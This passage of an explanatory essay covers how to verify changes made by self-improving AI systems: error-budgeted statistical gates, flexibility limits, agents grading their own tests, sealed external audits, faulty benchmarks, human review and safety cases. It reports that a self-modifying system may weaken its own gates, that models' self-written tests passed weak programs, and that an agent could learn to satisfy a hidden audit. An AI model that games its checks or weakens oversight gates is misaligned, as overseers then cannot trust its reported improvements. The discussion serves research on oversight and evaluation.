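These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), and all but the first and last terms cancel when these differences are added. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed that sum, even if the tests aren't independent.

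Each test must use fresh samples, and the system must commit to the new version, the old version and the scoring rule before drawing those samples. It must also deduct the test's share of the budget before the test starts. The deduction stands even if the system abandons the test, because otherwise it could keep restarting the test until it got a lucky result. No change may alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

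One of the tests works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets a fifth of her money on the new version each time it is compared with the old one. She wins that amount if the new version does better and loses it if it does worse. If the new version is no better on average, her expected wealth never grows, so her chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. The first test accepts the change if she reaches $40, and the tenth requires $2,200. The checker can look at her winnings during the test and stop early without increasing the chance of error.

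With a 5% budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change raises the designers' chosen average score. This doesn't ensure that the score measures the right thing, and it doesn't limit rare disasters. A change could pass by raising the average score by two points even if it introduces a fatal error once in ten million tasks. Ruling out errors that rare would still take the enormous number of trials required by the rule of three.

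Wu and colleagues tested the approach on a program that estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each area into strips. Each proposed change altered the number of strips. They ran the program 2,000 times, with 40 proposals in each run.

| Rule for accepting changes | Runs that accepted a change that wasn't an improvement | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen of eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
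| Screen, then a test at the 5% level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test using the error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Careful testing prevented the errors but used about nine times the resources of the quick screen. Testing each change separately at the 5% level worked just as well as using the shared budget and used fewer resources. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and the runs ended with lower scores because the stricter tests also rejected more real improvements. These experiments don't show that sharing the budget helps in practice, although 40 proposals are far fewer than the 1,000 useless changes in the example above. Over a long series of changes, only the shared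 budget guarantees a limit on the total risk.

The budget makes later improvements harder to accept. In the simulations, each test could use at most 512 comparisons, each scored −1 or 1. The test at the 5% level had a 28.7% chance of accepting an improvement of 0.1 on that scale. Under the budget, the chance was 4.6% on the tenth test and 1.0% on the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test stays below a fixed limit, the system will accept only a finite number of changes.

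The system can avoid this by collecting more evidence for later tests. By their formula, which uses Hoeffding's bound, about 2,400 comparisons are enough for the first test to have a 90% chance of accepting an improvement of 0.1. The thousandth test needs about 6,300 and the billionth about 13,400. This increase is modest. Improvements often get smaller as a system gets better, which is a larger difficulty because halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

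In a test on a real learning system, Wu and colleagues trained a program to classify images and proposed two changes to it. On 25,000 random comparisons, the first new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the change. The second new version had looked slightly better during development, but its counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. Two decisions can't show how often the gate would be wrong over a long series. Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the lower bounds in their graphs were below zero.

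### Changes that expand what a system can learn

Some self-changes give a system more ways to fit its data, which can make a good fit less informative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a program that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus, according to the sign of a polynomial. A straight line changes sign at most once, so it can't produce the labels plus, minus, plus, but a quadratic can. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labels on *d* + 1 numbers. If the program raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can eventually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit gives no reason to expect it to label the next number correctly.

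The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which a family of rules can produce every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree up to *d*, it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that some finite amount of data is enough for reliable learning, whatever source the data come from, if and only if the family of all rules that a system could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension.

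Limiting the flexibility of each version separately isn't enough. Each version might use only a single rule, which has a VC dimension of zero. But if the system can switch from any rule to any other after seeing the data, it is as flexible as a system that can choose from all of them at once.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose two gates. One requires each change to reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin. The other requires the new version to stay within a family of limited VC dimension, which the designers fix before seeing those data. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount. For example, if the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and each change must reduce the error by at least one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. Unlike the Statistical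 Gödel Machine, this system can reuse the same validation data for every change, because the margin allows for the rule in the family whose validation error most understates its true error.

That allowance can be very large. One simple limit for a coding agent would be the length of the code it can edit. With 100 kilobytes of editable code, or 800,000 bits, the VC dimension could be as high as 800,000. Limiting the error in the validation scores to one percentage point would then take billions of test tasks, by the formula of Wang and colleagues. In practice, large neural networks often do well on new data even when they are flexible enough to fit random labels. So a system that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it gets.

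The two gates must also stay in place. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that can modify the gates may have a reason to weaken them, and that any gate added to protect them would need protection too. They say they haven't fully solved the problem. EURISKO's protected code solved it only by limiting what the program could change.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Many coding agents write their own tests, since people can't write a new set after every edit. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent revises both its program and the tests for that program. They asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and some tests, and the model could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers scored the programs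 in hidden games with slightly different conditions, such as actions sometimes being repeated.

In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. In the hidden games, 15 of the 35 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests in every game:

| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's program in hidden games | Score on its own tests |
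|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

Even a model that isn't cheating can write a flawed program that passes the model's own tests. If the model wrongly assumes that the ball in Breakout always moves in a certain way, it may write both a program and tests that rely on that assumption, and the program will pass. Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and later lost it. One of DeepSeek's Breakout programs scored 17.6 in the hidden games and a later version scored 7.5, but both passed close to 100% of DeepSeek's own tests.

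Guo and colleagues tried two rules for improving the models' tests. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule led to worse final programs than having no rule for four of the six models they compared. Neither rule requires the new program to be better than the current one under the conditions that matter.

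Their remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), makes this comparison in an audit that the model cannot see or change. The model receives only the audit's decision to accept or reject its proposal. If the new program is clearly worse, SEAL restores the previous program and its tests. On Breakout, all six models had higher average final scores with SEAL than without it, and Gemini-3-Flash averaged 30.0 instead of 7.9. When Guo and colleagues also gave the models the audit scores, five of the six did worse than with SEAL, and the sixth did equally well.

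Each of these averages comes from only three runs, and some runs differed widely. In a smaller comparison with four models and an equal number of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the model's own tests but restored the previous version after a rejection reached 13.9. So most of SEAL's gain in that comparison came from being able to keep a good program, and the hidden audit added a little more.

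The hidden audit is also a proxy. In one run with SEAL, a change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the hidden games from 17.6 to 13.8. The model can also learn something about the audit from each decision. It would learn little from ten decisions, but a system that made thousands of proposals might learn to satisfy the audit.

SEAL accepts a program that scores slightly worse than the current one, because a small apparent loss may be due to chance. If it allowed a 5% loss each time, ten losses in a row would leave about 60% of the original score. Wu and colleagues note that Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this kind of decline in 2021, in medical software that manufacturers keep updating. Comparing each new program with both the latest one and the best earlier one would help limit the decline.

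A hidden audit is easy to build for Atari because the games already have scores, but auditing a change to how an AI gives advice or does research first requires someone to decide what to measure.

### When the outside test is wrong

Tests written by people can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had reviewed it, and they described all its tasks as solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

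The faulty tests made the benchmark incomplete, in the sense used for gates, because it rejected correct answers. A pass was also weaker evidence because models had seen the problems and might have remembered the solutions. An agent that uses such a benchmark to select its changes could learn to write code that passes the faulty tests instead of correct code.

The audit doesn't invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. Every agent in the experiment used the same language model on the same benchmark, so memorization from training can't by itself explain why later agents did better. Memorization could still have contributed if the new tools made remembered solutions easier to use. This is less of a concern for the Polyglot results, because Zhang and colleagues considered that benchmark's tasks less likely to have appeared in the model's training.

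Keeping a test outside the AI's control stops the AI from weakening it, but doesn't make the test correct. Someone also has to review the test, especially the answers it rejects, because a developer who looks only at the answers that passed will never find a correct one that failed.

### Human review and safety cases

AI companies already use AI systems to write much of the code they use to build new ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Merging means adding a change to the shared code, which developers usually do after automatic tests and a review. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone checked the code.

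If people have to review every change, their time limits how much they can check. Suppose one change in twenty has a serious fault, and an engineer reviews ten changes a day and catches 90% of the faults. She misses about one fault every twenty days. If AI triples the number of changes and she catches only 60% of the faults because she has to hurry, she misses about twelve every twenty days.

Automatic checks can save a human reviewer time if they cover whole categories of error, such as memory faults that a proof can rule out. An AI reviewer can also help, but less so if it shares the blind spots of the AI that wrote the change. If the human reviewer reads only a random sample of the changes, she can estimate how many of the rest are faulty, but she hasn't verified any change she didn't read. Her approval also does little to verify a change if she would have approved a faulty one just as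 readily.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. Verification would mean that a reviewer examines the argument and evidence and finds that they support the conclusion. The evidence can include test results, but the developer also has to explain why they apply to the system.

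Developers who write a safety case before training cannot yet test the model it covers. They could argue by analogy from earlier models, but the analogy is weakest when the new model gains an ability that the earlier ones lacked. They could instead argue that limits on the model's access to networks and tools will prevent it from doing serious harm during training, whatever it learns. Engineers can test many of those limits in advance, although a more capable model might find a way around them that the tests missed.

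The value of a safety case also depends on who reviews it. If the company that wants to start the run writes the argument, chooses the evidence and decides whether both are good enough, the same mistaken assumptions can affect all three steps, much as the mistaken assumptions of Guo and colleagues' models affected both the programs and the tests they wrote.
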